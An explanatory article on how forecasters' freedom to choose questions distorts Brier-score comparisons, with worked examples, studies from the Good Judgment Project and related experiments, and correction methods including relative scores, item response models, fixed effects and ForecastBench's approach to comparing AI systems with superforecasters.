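# How forecasters' choice of questions affects comparisons of their accuracy

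## How can the choice of questions make a weaker forecaster look better?

A forecasting platform is a website that publishes questions about future events, such as whether a government will fall by a given date, and collects users' probabilities for the answers. Once the outcome is known, the platform scores everyone who took part. Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, groups many of its questions into tournaments, often with a nonprofit or a government agency, and awards cash prizes and medals to the most accurate forecasters. Good Judgment, the company behind the platform Good Judgment Open, draws the people it calls superforecasters from the top 2% of users there, according to Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

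On most of these sites, forecasters choose which questions to answer, which is called question selection. Two people's scores are therefore usually based on different sets of questions, and one set may have been much easier than the other.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. Some studies double these numbers. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, use a version that runs from 0 to 2, in which a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5. Doubling doesn't change how forecasters rank, but readers need to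 know which version a score uses.

Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster states f. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is f². The expected score is then

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, derive the same split for medical risk models and call the first term irreducible uncertainty. It is zero for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to, and peaks at 0.25 for a coin toss. Since the second term is zero only when f equals p, a forecaster who has decided to answer a question gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability. Statisticians call a score with this property "strictly proper",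 but the property has no bearing on which questions a forecaster should answer.

The first term can easily outweigh the second. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) calculates that misjudging a probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whereas moving from an event with probability 0.1 to one with probability 0.2 adds 0.07, even for a forecaster who knows both probabilities exactly. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that gave every patient's exact risk had a median score of 0.168 in one population, while a model that overestimated risk by 0.1 had a median of 0.064 in another. Hoessly lists the belief that a lower Brier score always means a better model among the common misconceptions.

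We can observe an event's outcome but not its "true probability", which depends on what information one counts. An election that stands at 60–40 on the public polls might be 90–10 for someone with better private ones. So p(1 − p) is a floor for people working from the same information. A more practical notion is question difficulty, which is how large an error forecasters in general make on a question. A question can be difficult because the event really is close to a coin toss, or because most people misread it.

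### Ann and Ben

Suppose some questions are easy, about events with a true probability of 0.05, and others are hard, about events with a true probability of 0.40. Ann knows these probabilities and states them. Ben overestimates both, stating 0.15 for the easy questions and 0.60 for the hard ones. Each answers 100 questions, but they choose different proportions of easy and hard ones.

| | Expected score, easy question | Expected score, hard question | Questions answered | Expected average |
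|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.2015 |
| Ben | 0.0475 + 0.01 = 0.0575 | 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.102 |

Ben is worse than Ann on every question of either kind, but he looks twice as good on a leaderboard. His expected average score would have been 0.2355 on Ann's questions, and hers would have been 0.086 on his. Ann would have the better expected score on either set, so Ben's whole lead comes from the mix of questions each answered. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

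A longer record of a thousand questions each, in the same proportions, would not correct the ranking and would make it look more certain. If the outcomes are independent, chance typically moves a 100-question average by about 0.012 for Ann and 0.014 for Ben, already far less than the gap of nearly 0.1 between them.

A smaller imbalance can also put Ben ahead. Suppose Ann splits her questions evenly between easy and hard, for an expected average score of about 0.144. Ben's expected average matches hers if 39% of his questions are hard and is better if the share is any smaller, even though his errors of 10 and 20 percentage points are not small.

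Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, give an example from sport. A given probability earns the same score whether the game is between the best and worst teams in the league or between two evenly matched ones, so someone who forecasts only the mismatches can score well without knowing much about the sport. The same problem affects comparisons of AI systems. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that Brier scores are not comparable across questions with different base rates (how often events of each kind occur). Some evaluations now allow for this. For example, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reports AI forecasters' errors both before and after adjusting for the questions each system answered.

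### The incentive to skip

Ben may not have chosen his questions to improve his average score. But a forecaster who cares about that average has a reason to do so. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) gives this incentive as a reason for not ranking people by raw Brier scores.

Sempere and Lawsen formalized this incentive as a theorem. If a forecaster's average score so far is p(1 − p), for some p below one half, a new question with true probability q can lower that average in expectation only if q is below p or above 1 − p. This is because the best expected score on the new question is q(1 − q). If q is between p and 1 − p, the question will raise the average in expectation, even if the forecaster knows q exactly.

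With p = 0.2, the average score is 0.16. A forecaster who wants to keep that average low benefits from answering a question at 0.1, where the expected score is 0.09, and skipping one at 0.3, where it is 0.21. Suppose the 0.16 comes from 100 questions and the forecaster then answers 50 more at 0.3. The average can be expected to worsen to about 0.177, even if the forecaster states the exact probability every time.

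Sempere and Lawsen also show that a forecaster with a decent average score is certain to worsen it by admitting that a question is close to even. If the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16, for example, any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 will worsen it whether or not the event happens, because the forecast will be off by more than 0.4, the square root of 0.16.

Real forecasters do not know the true probabilities, so fewer questions will improve their average score. Someone whose forecasts are typically off by 0.1 scores 0.01 worse on average, so if their average is 0.16, they can expect to lower it only with events whose probability is below about 0.18 or above about 0.82. The range shrinks as the average improves. At an average of 0.09, only events with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 can be expected to lower it further. If forecasters keep selecting questions this way, the best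 average goes to whoever answers only questions that are nearly settled.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularised superforecasting, advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen grant that selectivity can direct attention to where it is useful, but they argue that people who consult forecasts need answers to particular questions, and that skill at finding easier ones should not be rewarded. The incentive to be selective depends on scores being averaged. If a platform instead adds up points across questions, as Metaculus did when Sempere and Lawsen wrote, forecasters have a reason to answer as many as possible.

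All of this assumes that forecasters can tell easy questions from hard ones. Bo and colleagues think it safe to assume that forecasters choose strategically, favouring subjects they know and events they expect to be predictable, and that their scores typically overstate their expertise as a result. An experiment gives some reason not to take this for granted. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, gave 270 novices recruited online a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 geopolitical questions. Each person forecast three of them, and the most accurate tenth shared a $500 bonus. People with the three-question menu had to answer every question, while those with long menus had much more room to find easy ones. Yet the researchers found no evidence that restricting the choice made forecasts less accurate.

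The study used only three questions per person, and its sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. The participants were also beginners, and Widmer and colleagues suggest that superforecasters may be better at judging what they can predict. Still, one would want to see which questions a forecaster actually took before concluding that freedom to choose had inflated their record.

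### Why forecasters skip questions

A forecaster may skip a question, leaving a blank in the data, for at least four reasons. The question may look hard, or the forecaster may know nothing about the subject. They may not have time, since tournaments often pose far more questions than one person could research. They may also be trying to protect their score.

The reasons for the blanks determine what an analyst can do about them. The standard classification of these reasons comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it with a weighing scale. If the scale loses some readings because its batteries ran out, the data are missing completely at random, and the remaining readings are a fair sample. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone wrote down the surface each time, the data are missing at random, because among objects weighed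 on the same surface, the gaps are unrelated to weight. If the scale fails more often on heavy objects, and nothing in the records accounts for that, the data are missing not at random. The term "missing at random" is misleading, because it allows for large and systematic gaps as long as the recorded information accounts for them.

When a forecaster skips a question, the score they would have earned on it is missing from the comparison. Lack of time is often the least harmful reason for skipping. A forecaster who is ill for a month misses the questions that open that month. Even if the month falls in an election season full of close races, an analyst can use the recorded dates to compare forecasters within the same period. Lack of time distorts the comparison more when a busy forecaster skips the questions that need the most research and would have done badly on them.

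Now suppose Ben skipped hard questions because he could see they were hard. His blanks can still be missing at random if the questions' difficulty can be estimated from the data (from other people's scores, for example) and if he would have done no worse on the hard questions he skipped than on the hard ones he answered. His plain average is still misleading, but an analyst can correct the comparison by accounting for difficulty. Relative scores and item response models both aim to do this. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together.

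Skipping questions for lack of knowledge distorts comparisons more than skipping them for difficulty. Suppose a third forecaster, Cara, follows economics closely and states the correct 0.40 on hard economic questions. She skips equally hard questions about wars, where the correct probability is also 0.40 but she would state 0.60. Her expected score is 0.24 on the questions she answers and would have been 0.28 on the ones she skipped. Other forecasters find the two kinds equally hard, so correcting for difficulty doesn't change her score, and the data don't show the 0.04 difference. Her skipped forecasts are missing not at random. Sorting the questions by topic would help only if she had answered at least a few about wars.

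A forecaster who is protecting a score can produce either kind of gap. If they skip every question on which the crowd's forecast lies between 20% and 80%, their choices depend on a number the platform has recorded. But they may also skip questions because they privately suspect they would do badly, and the platform has no record of that. Neither the gaps nor any test on the observed scores can show an analyst which has happened, because that would require the scores on the skipped questions, which nobody has. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) directly addresses the separate question of whether the pattern of skipping also reveals who is good.

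Much of the research on these problems uses data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants chose which events to forecast. According to Bo and colleagues, over 4,300 forecasters made roughly 458,000 forecasts on over 300 events in the first three years, and almost 66% of the possible forecasts were missing. If two participants had each answered a random third of 300 events, they would have had only about 33 in common. But people choose events based on their interests and expertise, so some pairs presumably shared many more and others almost none.

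To avoid so many gaps, Bo and colleagues began with a much denser part of the data, covering 241 of the most active participants and 157 events, with only 8% of forecasts missing. They assumed those forecasts were missing at random, which probably affects the results little when so few are missing. With 66% missing, the results would depend on that assumption much more. The 241 people who answered nearly everything are also less than 6% of the forecasters.

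## What did the 2017 study find about how good and bad forecasters choose?

The few people who answer nearly every question may just have more time, or they may also be better forecasters. If they are better, the number of questions a person answers is evidence about their ability, which an analyst who looks only at scores ignores. In 2017, Merkle and colleagues asked whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently and, if so, whether an analyst can use those choices to estimate ability. This account of their study is based on its abstract and on what later papers report about it.

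Merkle and colleagues found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones. They extended an existing psychometric model of forecasts, probably an item response model, to include data on which questions each person selected, and found that the extended model can make use of this difference. They compared it with a simpler model, in part to examine the assumption that a single number can describe a forecaster's ability. They concluded that selection data can be useful in addition to the forecasts themselves. The abstract gives no figures for how many more questions good forecasters select or how much the selection data help.

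The number of questions a forecaster has answered can be evidence of skill, even before any forecasts are scored. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of all forecasters are good, and that 40% of the good ones but only 20% of the weak ones answer more than 100 questions. A forecaster who has answered more than 100 then has a 67% chance of being good, compared with 43% for one who has answered fewer. The count matters most while few questions have resolved, because a long run of scores would eventually outweigh it.

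Bennett (2020), in *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, describes the finding more strongly, saying that the most accurate forecasters selected "a much broader range of questions than their peers". This description is probably reliable, because Bennett's supervisor, Mark Steyvers, co-wrote the 2017 study. But the 2017 study's abstract mentions only the number of questions, not their range, and a forecaster could answer a hundred questions that are all about elections.

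### Does the study show that question choice biases comparisons?

The study's abstract reports that people's choices of questions contain information about their ability. This is a different point from the one Ann and Ben's scores showed, which is that question choice can bias a comparison.

Suppose a platform has 50 easy and 50 hard questions of the kind Ann and Ben faced. Ann, the better forecaster, answers all of them, for an expected average of 0.144. Ben answers only 30. If he picks them at random, his expected average is 0.169 and the leaderboard ranks them correctly. If 24 of his 30 are easy, his expected average is 0.102 and he ranks above Ann. The better forecaster answers more questions in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether the averages are misleading.

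Raw averages may well understate the skill of forecasters who answer nearly every question, because they can't avoid the hard ones. This is an inference from the abstract, not one of its findings, and it holds only if forecasters who answer fewer questions tend to favour easier ones.

The abstract also mentions that the model could give forecasters an unusual incentive to take part. An ability estimate that rises with the number of answers would give them a reason to attempt more questions, unlike an average Brier score. The risk is that once forecasters know this, weak ones will also answer more questions, making the number of answers a poorer guide to who is good.

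### The model behind the study

The model that the researchers extended was probably the one that Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues published in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (2016). It uses the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred, so higher is always better. It converts this probability to the probit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. On that scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The converted forecast, y, is

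y = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀) exp(−b₂t) + λθ + e

θ is the forecaster's ability, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across forecasters, and t is the time left until the question resolves. The question's easiness is b₀ when resolution is far off and b₁ at resolution, and b₂ determines how quickly it moves from one to the other. λ is how much ability matters on that question, and e is the part of the forecast that the other terms don't explain. Each question has its own b₀, b₁ and λ, but all questions share b₂.

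On a question with b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, a forecaster one standard deviation above average who answers long before it resolves has an expected y of 0.5, which corresponds to putting 69% on the correct outcome. A forecaster one standard deviation below average who waits until the last moment has an expected y of 1, or 84%. The weaker forecaster looks better only because they answered later. When forecasters choose to answer can therefore distort a comparison much as which questions they choose can, and the model is designed to allow for both.

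Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts on 133 two-option questions. The forecasts came from 241 very active participants, the same group that Bo and colleagues later analyzed. To test the model, Merkle and colleagues deleted 30% of the forecasts at random and tried to predict them from the rest. The model explained 43% of the variance in the deleted forecasts. A model that used only the question explained about 15%, and one that used only the forecaster explained about 5%. Even in this committed group, knowing the question helped more in predicting a forecast than knowing who made it.

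The 2017 study also tested how well ten of a person's forecasts could substitute for a longer record. Ability estimates based on ten forecasts had an average correlation of 0.73 with estimates based on the same people's 66 other forecasts, compared with 0.48 for raw Brier scores. Each measure was used to predict only itself, so the test shows that the model's estimates are more stable, but not that they predict Brier scores better.

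The two measures often rank forecasters differently. Their rank correlation was only −0.43 (negative because low Brier scores are good) among people who had answered almost the same questions. The model rewards forecasters for bold, correct predictions and penalises them only lightly for bold, wrong ones. Merkle and colleagues found this appealing, but acknowledged that the measure, unlike the Brier score, is not proper. If the 2017 model shares this feature, the "good forecasters" who select more questions may not be quite the same people who have the best Brier scores.

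The researchers doubted that forecasts in the project's full data were missing at random. For data with many gaps, they suggested giving each forecaster a second number, called "response propensity". It would help predict both whether the person answers a question and how good their forecast is when they do. If people who answer a lot tend to forecast well, the gaps can then help estimate their accuracy. The 2017 extension may have followed this plan.

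### Why might better forecasters answer more?

One possible reason is practice, since people who answer more questions get more feedback and may improve because of it. Another is spare time, which lets people research each question properly and also answer more of them. Enthusiasm could have the same effect. None of these explanations requires any skill at choosing questions.

The link can help identify good forecasters whatever its cause, but the cause matters to anyone trying to improve forecasters. If practice produces the link, weak forecasters would benefit from answering more questions, but if spare time produces it, pressing busy people to answer more would mostly lead to hurried forecasts.

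Other evidence from the Good Judgment Project weakens the case for the link. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an analysis by Mellers and colleagues (2015) in which people who attempted more questions had slightly worse scores. The correlation was 0.07, which is close to zero but in the opposite direction to the 2017 finding. People who spent more time deliberating had better scores (−0.30, where lower scores are better), as did those who made more forecasts per question (−0.49). Going by these correlations, effort on each question is a better sign of accuracy than the number of questions attempted. The scores were standardised to compare each person with others on the same question, so a preference for hard questions is unlikely to explain the conflict with the 2017 finding. The two analyses may have covered different participants or seasons, or the 2017 model may have measured ability differently.

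Bo and colleagues measured the ability of 130 of the very active forecasters over the tournament's first three years, then followed them into the fourth. They used three measures of each person's ability: the average Brier score, the estimate from the 2016 model and an estimate from their own model. Together, these explained 12% of the variance in how many events people forecast in the fourth year, compared with 42% of the variance in accuracy.

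Practice in the fourth year can't have caused ability in the first three, but lasting enthusiasm or spare time could have produced both the ability and the later volume. The project may also have strengthened the link by putting its superforecasters together in elite teams each year, which may have encouraged them to answer more questions. Of the 241 people from whom these 130 came, 91 were superforecasters. But everyone in the sample had already answered nearly every question, so volume varied less among them, and the link could be stronger among forecasters in general.

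### Experiments with chosen and assigned questions

Because tournament data can't show directly how choosing questions affects a person's score, Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues ran experiments, published as *Making a Wiser Crowd* (2018). They used trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether North America or Asia is the larger continent.

In the first experiment, 166 people recruited online each saw 100 questions, in blocks of 20, and answered five from each block. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to choose their five or to be given five at random. Half the participants saw easy questions and half saw hard ones. A second experiment, with 118 people and the easy questions, added a group who could answer as many as they liked and answered 44 on average.

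| Experiment and group | Individual accuracy | Average share of correct answers per question | Accuracy of majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, easy: assigned | 67.3% | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| First, easy: chose 5 of every 20 | 86.1% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| First, hard: assigned | 48.6% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| First, hard: chose 5 of every 20 | 53.9% | 56.9% | 58.5% |
| Second, easy: assigned | 69.2% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
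| Second, easy: chose 5 of every 20 | 83.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| Second, easy: chose freely | 82.8% | 76.1% | 82.0% |

On the easy questions in the first experiment, choosing which questions to answer raised individual accuracy by 19 percentage points. The researchers had formed the groups at random, so the choosers were presumably no more knowledgeable than the others, although anyone comparing their scores would have thought they were. On the hard questions the gap was 5 points, too small to show whether choosing had helped individuals at all.

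Part of the choosers' advantage came from picking questions that were easy for everyone. The third column gives each question equal weight, which removes most of the benefit of choosing popular questions. The gap on easy questions then shrinks from 19 points to 12 in the first experiment, and from about 14 to between 5 and 7 in the second. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to people choosing questions they personally knew the answer to. In the first experiment, Bennett also found strong evidence that the choosers did better than the other group on the same easy questions.

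The experiment reproduced Cara's case. The missing forecasts were not missing at random, and correcting for each question's general difficulty would still have made the forecasters who chose their questions look more accurate than they were.

The crowd results were less consistent. In the first experiment, the majority answer was right more often when people chose their questions, even though nobody chose seven of the easy questions, which the researchers scored as coin tosses. In the second, the group that chose five of every 20 questions did no better than the assigned group by this measure. The group that chose freely did somewhat better, though the evidence for its advantage was much stronger in the share of correct answers per question.

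Much of this may not carry over to forecasting. Widmer and colleagues point out that trivia questions already have answers, so people need only recognise what they know to choose well. Forecasters have to judge what they will be good at predicting, which may be much harder. In the researchers' experiment with menus of different lengths, people who chose from all 25 questions rated their own knowledge of their topics higher than people with no choice did, but their forecasts were no more accurate. In a companion study, Widmer and colleagues gave 307 people their three favourite questions and told some of them that the questions had been assigned at random. Accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, so people's belief that they have a choice doesn't seem to matter much either.

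### Using unanswerable questions to measure who knows when to skip

To measure how well people choose which questions to skip, Bennett mixed six questions with no correct answer into 94 ordinary trivia questions. One asked for the most prominent symptom of "Seradot's disease", which does not exist. People could avoid a mistake on these six questions only by skipping them, so the number they skipped measures how well they recognise their own ignorance.

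In two small experiments, with 35 and 32 participants, people who skipped more of the unanswerable questions were more accurate on the ordinary ones (correlations of 0.48 and 0.58). Bennett found a weaker correlation, 0.33, in older data from 92 participants at an Israeli university.

These people also skipped more of the ordinary questions, with correlations of 0.66 in both experiments and 0.86 in the older data. The apparently better participants therefore answered fewer questions, whereas the better forecasters in the 2017 study answered more. The tasks were very different, and trivia players can't research what they don't know. Accuracy in these experiments also excluded skipped questions, which favours people who skip. Someone who would get 75 of 100 questions right, including 10 of 20 pure guesses, scores 81% by skipping those 20. Part of the correlation with accuracy may come from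 this rather than from greater knowledge.

Bennett also used the unanswerable questions to select a better crowd. In the first experiment, the seven people who skipped all six averaged 80.7% correct on the ordinary questions, compared with 73.2% for everyone. Only two people passed the same test in the second experiment, so the method can leave very few forecasters.

### Limiting choice in a forecasting competition

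Bennett's team, SAGE, was able to restrict choice on real forecasting questions in a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Each week, about 600 paid online workers made five forecasts each, including two on questions that were new to them. For the first seven weeks of the phase that Bennett analysed, workers could choose any open question, and 54% of their forecasts went to the most popular quarter of the 111 questions available.

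Much of that effort appeared to be wasted. Bennett simulated a cap of 75 forecasts per question, which discarded about half of all forecasts. The crowd's average Brier score worsened only from 0.378 to 0.381, though only 18 questions had resolved at the time of the simulation. From the eighth week, the team let workers pick new questions only from the ten with the fewest forecasters.

Before the change, SAGE's crowd had an average Brier score of 0.389, worse than the 0.349 of a control team that IARPA ran. Afterwards, SAGE scored 0.319 and the control team 0.345. In Bennett's statistical test, the data fitted "no effect" about as well as they fitted a real effect, even though the improvement looks substantial.

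SAGE imposed the limit on all its workers from a single date, so the timing was not random either. Comparing SAGE with the control team helps account for changes in question difficulty, but not for other changes within SAGE. For example, its workers may have become more experienced, and its method of weighting forecasters by past accuracy had longer records to use. The scores are also for the whole crowd, whose forecasts could improve if more people were sent to neglected questions, even if no individual forecast any better.

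## Which scoring methods correct for question choice, and what do they miss?

SAGE could limit its workers' choice of questions in advance, but most analysts receive the forecasts after people have chosen and have to adjust the scores instead. The adjustment can matter a great deal because scores can depend much more on the question than on the forecaster. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a study of seven AI models, the question accounts for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for only 0.5%.

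### Shared questions only

The simplest correction is to drop every question that only one of two forecasters answered, then average the difference between their scores on the rest:

D = average of (Ann's score − Ben's score) over shared questions

If Ann and Ben share 20 easy and 20 hard questions, the expected value of D is −0.025, in Ann's favour. The method doesn't require an estimate of question difficulty, but it assumes that the shared questions are a fair sample of the ones we care about.

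*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example of how much question choice can affect a comparison. It reports accuracy on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. Murphy's AI system scored 73.3 over two rounds of questions, while xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 but entered only the first round. On the questions both answered, the gap was 1.4 points instead of 2.8, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.51).

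The overlap in questions shrinks quickly as more forecasters are compared. If each answers a random third of 300 questions, three forecasters will have about 11 in common and four will have about 4. Bo and colleagues point out that financial analysts who cover cars share no questions with those who cover telecommunications. Cara skips questions about wars, so the questions she shares with other forecasters are all on her good subject and don't reveal her weakness.

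### Subtracting the question's average

An analyst can keep all the questions by comparing each score with the average on the same question:

relative score = forecaster's score − average score on that question

Negative numbers are better than average. Suppose forecasters in general average 0.06 on the easy questions and 0.27 on the hard ones.

| | Relative score, easy | Relative score, hard | Average over questions answered |
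|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (20 easy, 80 hard) | −0.0125 | −0.03 | −0.0265 |
| Ben (80 easy, 20 hard) | −0.0025 | +0.01 | 0 |

Ann now correctly ranks ahead of Ben, but her relative score still depends on which questions she answers. It would be −0.0125 if she answered only easy questions and −0.03 if she answered only hard ones, because she can beat other forecasters by more on questions they find hard.

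Relative scores can still rank a worse forecaster first. Suppose Dan expects to score 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones, slightly worse than Ann on both. If he answers only hard questions, his relative score is −0.02. If Ann answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, hers is −0.016, so Dan ranks above her. This method gives good forecasters an incentive to choose hard questions, whereas a plain average favors choosing easy ones.

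Reporting scores separately for easy and hard questions helps correct for question choice. *Evolving with Open Worlds* averages the AI systems' forecasts on each question and sorts the questions into three tiers of difficulty by how uncertain that average is. It then compares relative scores within each tier. The sorting doesn't use outcomes, so a question that looked easy but ended in a surprise stays in the easy tier.

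The average also depends on who else answered. If only strong forecasters attempt a hard question, its average might be 0.24 instead of 0.27, and Ann's advantage disappears even though her forecasts are just as good. Subtracting the average is fair only if the questions attract equally good forecasters.

### Dividing by the spread

Researchers on the Good Judgment Project usually went a step further and divided by the standard deviation of people's scores on the question:

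standardised score = (average score − forecaster's score) / standard deviation

With this sign, a higher score is better. If the standard deviation is 0.025 on easy questions and 0.06 on hard ones, Ann is half a standard deviation better than average on both kinds, so her mix of questions no longer affects her score. This correction works only when a forecaster's lead over the average grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

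Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Suppose a question resolves "no", with an average score of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001. Someone who said 5% scores 0.0025, which is 1.5 standard deviations worse than average. On a contested question with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a forecaster would have to put 69% on the wrong answer to get the same penalty.

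Dividing by the spread of other people's scores can also reward dishonest forecasts. If their forecasts cluster closely around 10%, their scores vary about nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Division therefore gives an error about a ninth as much weight when the event happens as when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% then gets the best expected result by stating about 1%. Subtracting the average doesn't create this problem, since a forecaster can't change other people's scores.

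### Early and late forecasts

These corrections also don't remove the advantage of answering late. An event with a 40% chance in January may have a probability near 5% or 95% by June. Ann's expected score is 0.24 if she answers in January and 0.0475 if she waits until June. Her skill is the same, but comparing her score with a question average that mixes early and late forecasts would make her look more skilled if she waited.

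The usual remedy is to score people every day. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each person's latest forecast on each day the question is open. For days before a person's first forecast, it fills in the median score of those who had already answered. If Ann joins for the last 20 days of a 100-day question, her lead over the others has a fifth of the effect it would have had over all 100 days. This method assumes she would have scored at the median on the days she missed.

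Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts, each from a different person. This works well on questions that attract frequent forecasts, but on others those 11 may be weeks old, and anyone who forecasts just after important news will look skilled.

### Counting skipped questions as average

Relative scores don't determine how to treat questions a forecaster skipped. In part of their analysis, Karvetski and colleagues account for participation by multiplying a forecaster's mean standardised score by n/N, where n is the number of questions the person answered and N is the number available. This is equivalent to giving the person a score of zero, which is average, on every skipped question.

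Counting skipped questions as zero usefully encourages forecasters to answer any question on which they expect to beat the average, however hard it is. It works much less well as a measure of ability. Out of 100 questions, someone who averages +0.5 on 40 scores 0.20, while someone who averages +0.25 on 90 scores 0.225 and ranks higher despite having half the lead per question. Poor forecasters can also improve their scores by skipping questions. An average of −0.5 on ten questions becomes −0.05, which beats an average of −0.1 on all 100.

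Karvetski and colleagues found that this measure in one season of the Good Judgment Project correlated at 0.70, on average, with the same measure in the next. Some of that stability may come from busy people staying busy rather than from lasting skill.

### Item response models

In an item response model, a score counts for more or less depending on the question. The version that Bo and colleagues built gives the probability that a forecaster receives a particular Brier score, s, on a question:

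P(s) is proportional to exp[a(1 − s)(θ − b − ρ)]

θ is the forecaster's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The number a, called discrimination, determines how sharply good scores become more likely as ability rises. ρ is an adjustment for each possible score and is the same for all questions. To limit the possible scores, Bo and colleagues rounded every forecast to the nearest 20 percentage points.

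In effect, the model weights each of a person's Brier scores by the question's discrimination. Estimated discrimination ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, so some questions counted over 200 times as much as others. Questions on which most people did badly tended to get little weight, because many had ended in surprises that caught good and bad forecasters alike. That seems sensible, but the model also fitted poorly for 13 of the 32 events that ended in a change from the status quo, compared with only 7 of the 120 that didn't. It might therefore give too little credit to a forecaster who is good at predicting change.

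Bo and colleagues also assumed that abilities follow a bell curve. This assumption pulls the estimate for anyone with a short record towards the average, so a newcomer can't rank first after three lucky answers.

In the very active group, the model improved only slightly on a plain Brier average. Its ability estimates alone explained 39% of the variance in fourth-year Brier scores, while past Brier scores explained 37%. A small gain would be expected because this group left little question choice to correct. When Bo and colleagues refitted the model to 393 forecasters and 244 events, with 39.6% of the forecasts missing, the two sets of estimates for the 205 people in both samples correlated at 0.92.

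The researchers also simulated forecasts by 300 people on 157 events, deleted between 20% and 80% of the forecasts, and checked whether the model could recover the original abilities. The correlation between true and estimated ability was 0.97 with complete data. With 80% missing, it was 0.88 when the forecasts were missing at random and 0.85 when they were not. The typical error in an ability estimate roughly doubled, from 0.26 to about 0.5, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is 1.

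These results cover only a mild form of selection. In the "not at random" case, the chance that an answer was deleted depended on the forecaster's general ability, with weaker forecasters losing more answers, but not on the question. Each person's remaining answers were still a random sample of the events, so a plain average would not have favoured anyone either. The simulation therefore includes nobody like Ben, who takes mostly easy questions, or Cara, who skips questions she privately knows she would get wrong. It also gives every simulated forecaster a single ability, as the model assumes.

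This model treats a question's difficulty as fixed while the question is open, unlike the 2016 model of Merkle and colleagues. Its ability estimate for someone who habitually answers late will therefore include some of the advantage of answering late.

### Two-way fixed effects

A simpler way to estimate people and questions together is to give each forecaster one number and each question one number:

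score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

An analyst can start with each question's average score and measure how far each forecaster's scores typically fall from those averages. The analyst then re-estimates each question's difficulty, adjusting for the skill of the forecasters who answered it, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With this adjustment, a low average score no longer makes a question look easy when only good forecasters attempted it.

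The method can also compare people who share no questions, such as Ann and Cara, if each shares some with Ben. Each link in such a chain adds error. If every link has an independent uncertainty of 0.01, a chain of five has an uncertainty of about 0.022, nearly as large as the gap between Ann and Ben on their shared questions.

The method assumes that the gap between two people is the same on every question. But Ann's lead over Ben is 0.01 on easy questions and 0.04 on hard ones, so the estimate depends on which questions they both answered. The method also doesn't help with the questions Cara skipped.

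### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters, depends heavily on such corrections. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, and half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. An AI system must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, so entrants can't pick only the ones they like. The question sets differ because forecasters took part on different dates. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering later rounds.

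In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged that their comparison of GPT-4.5, then the best AI system, with superforecasters was "fully extrapolated" through other models, because the two had no questions in common.

For dataset questions, the institute uses two-way fixed effects. Older AI models link the questions from 2024 to current ones, which works only if the models' forecasting ability stays the same. But as a model's knowledge goes out of date, its scores worsen, which could make later questions look harder than they were and overstate the newer systems' accuracy. The institute therefore excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

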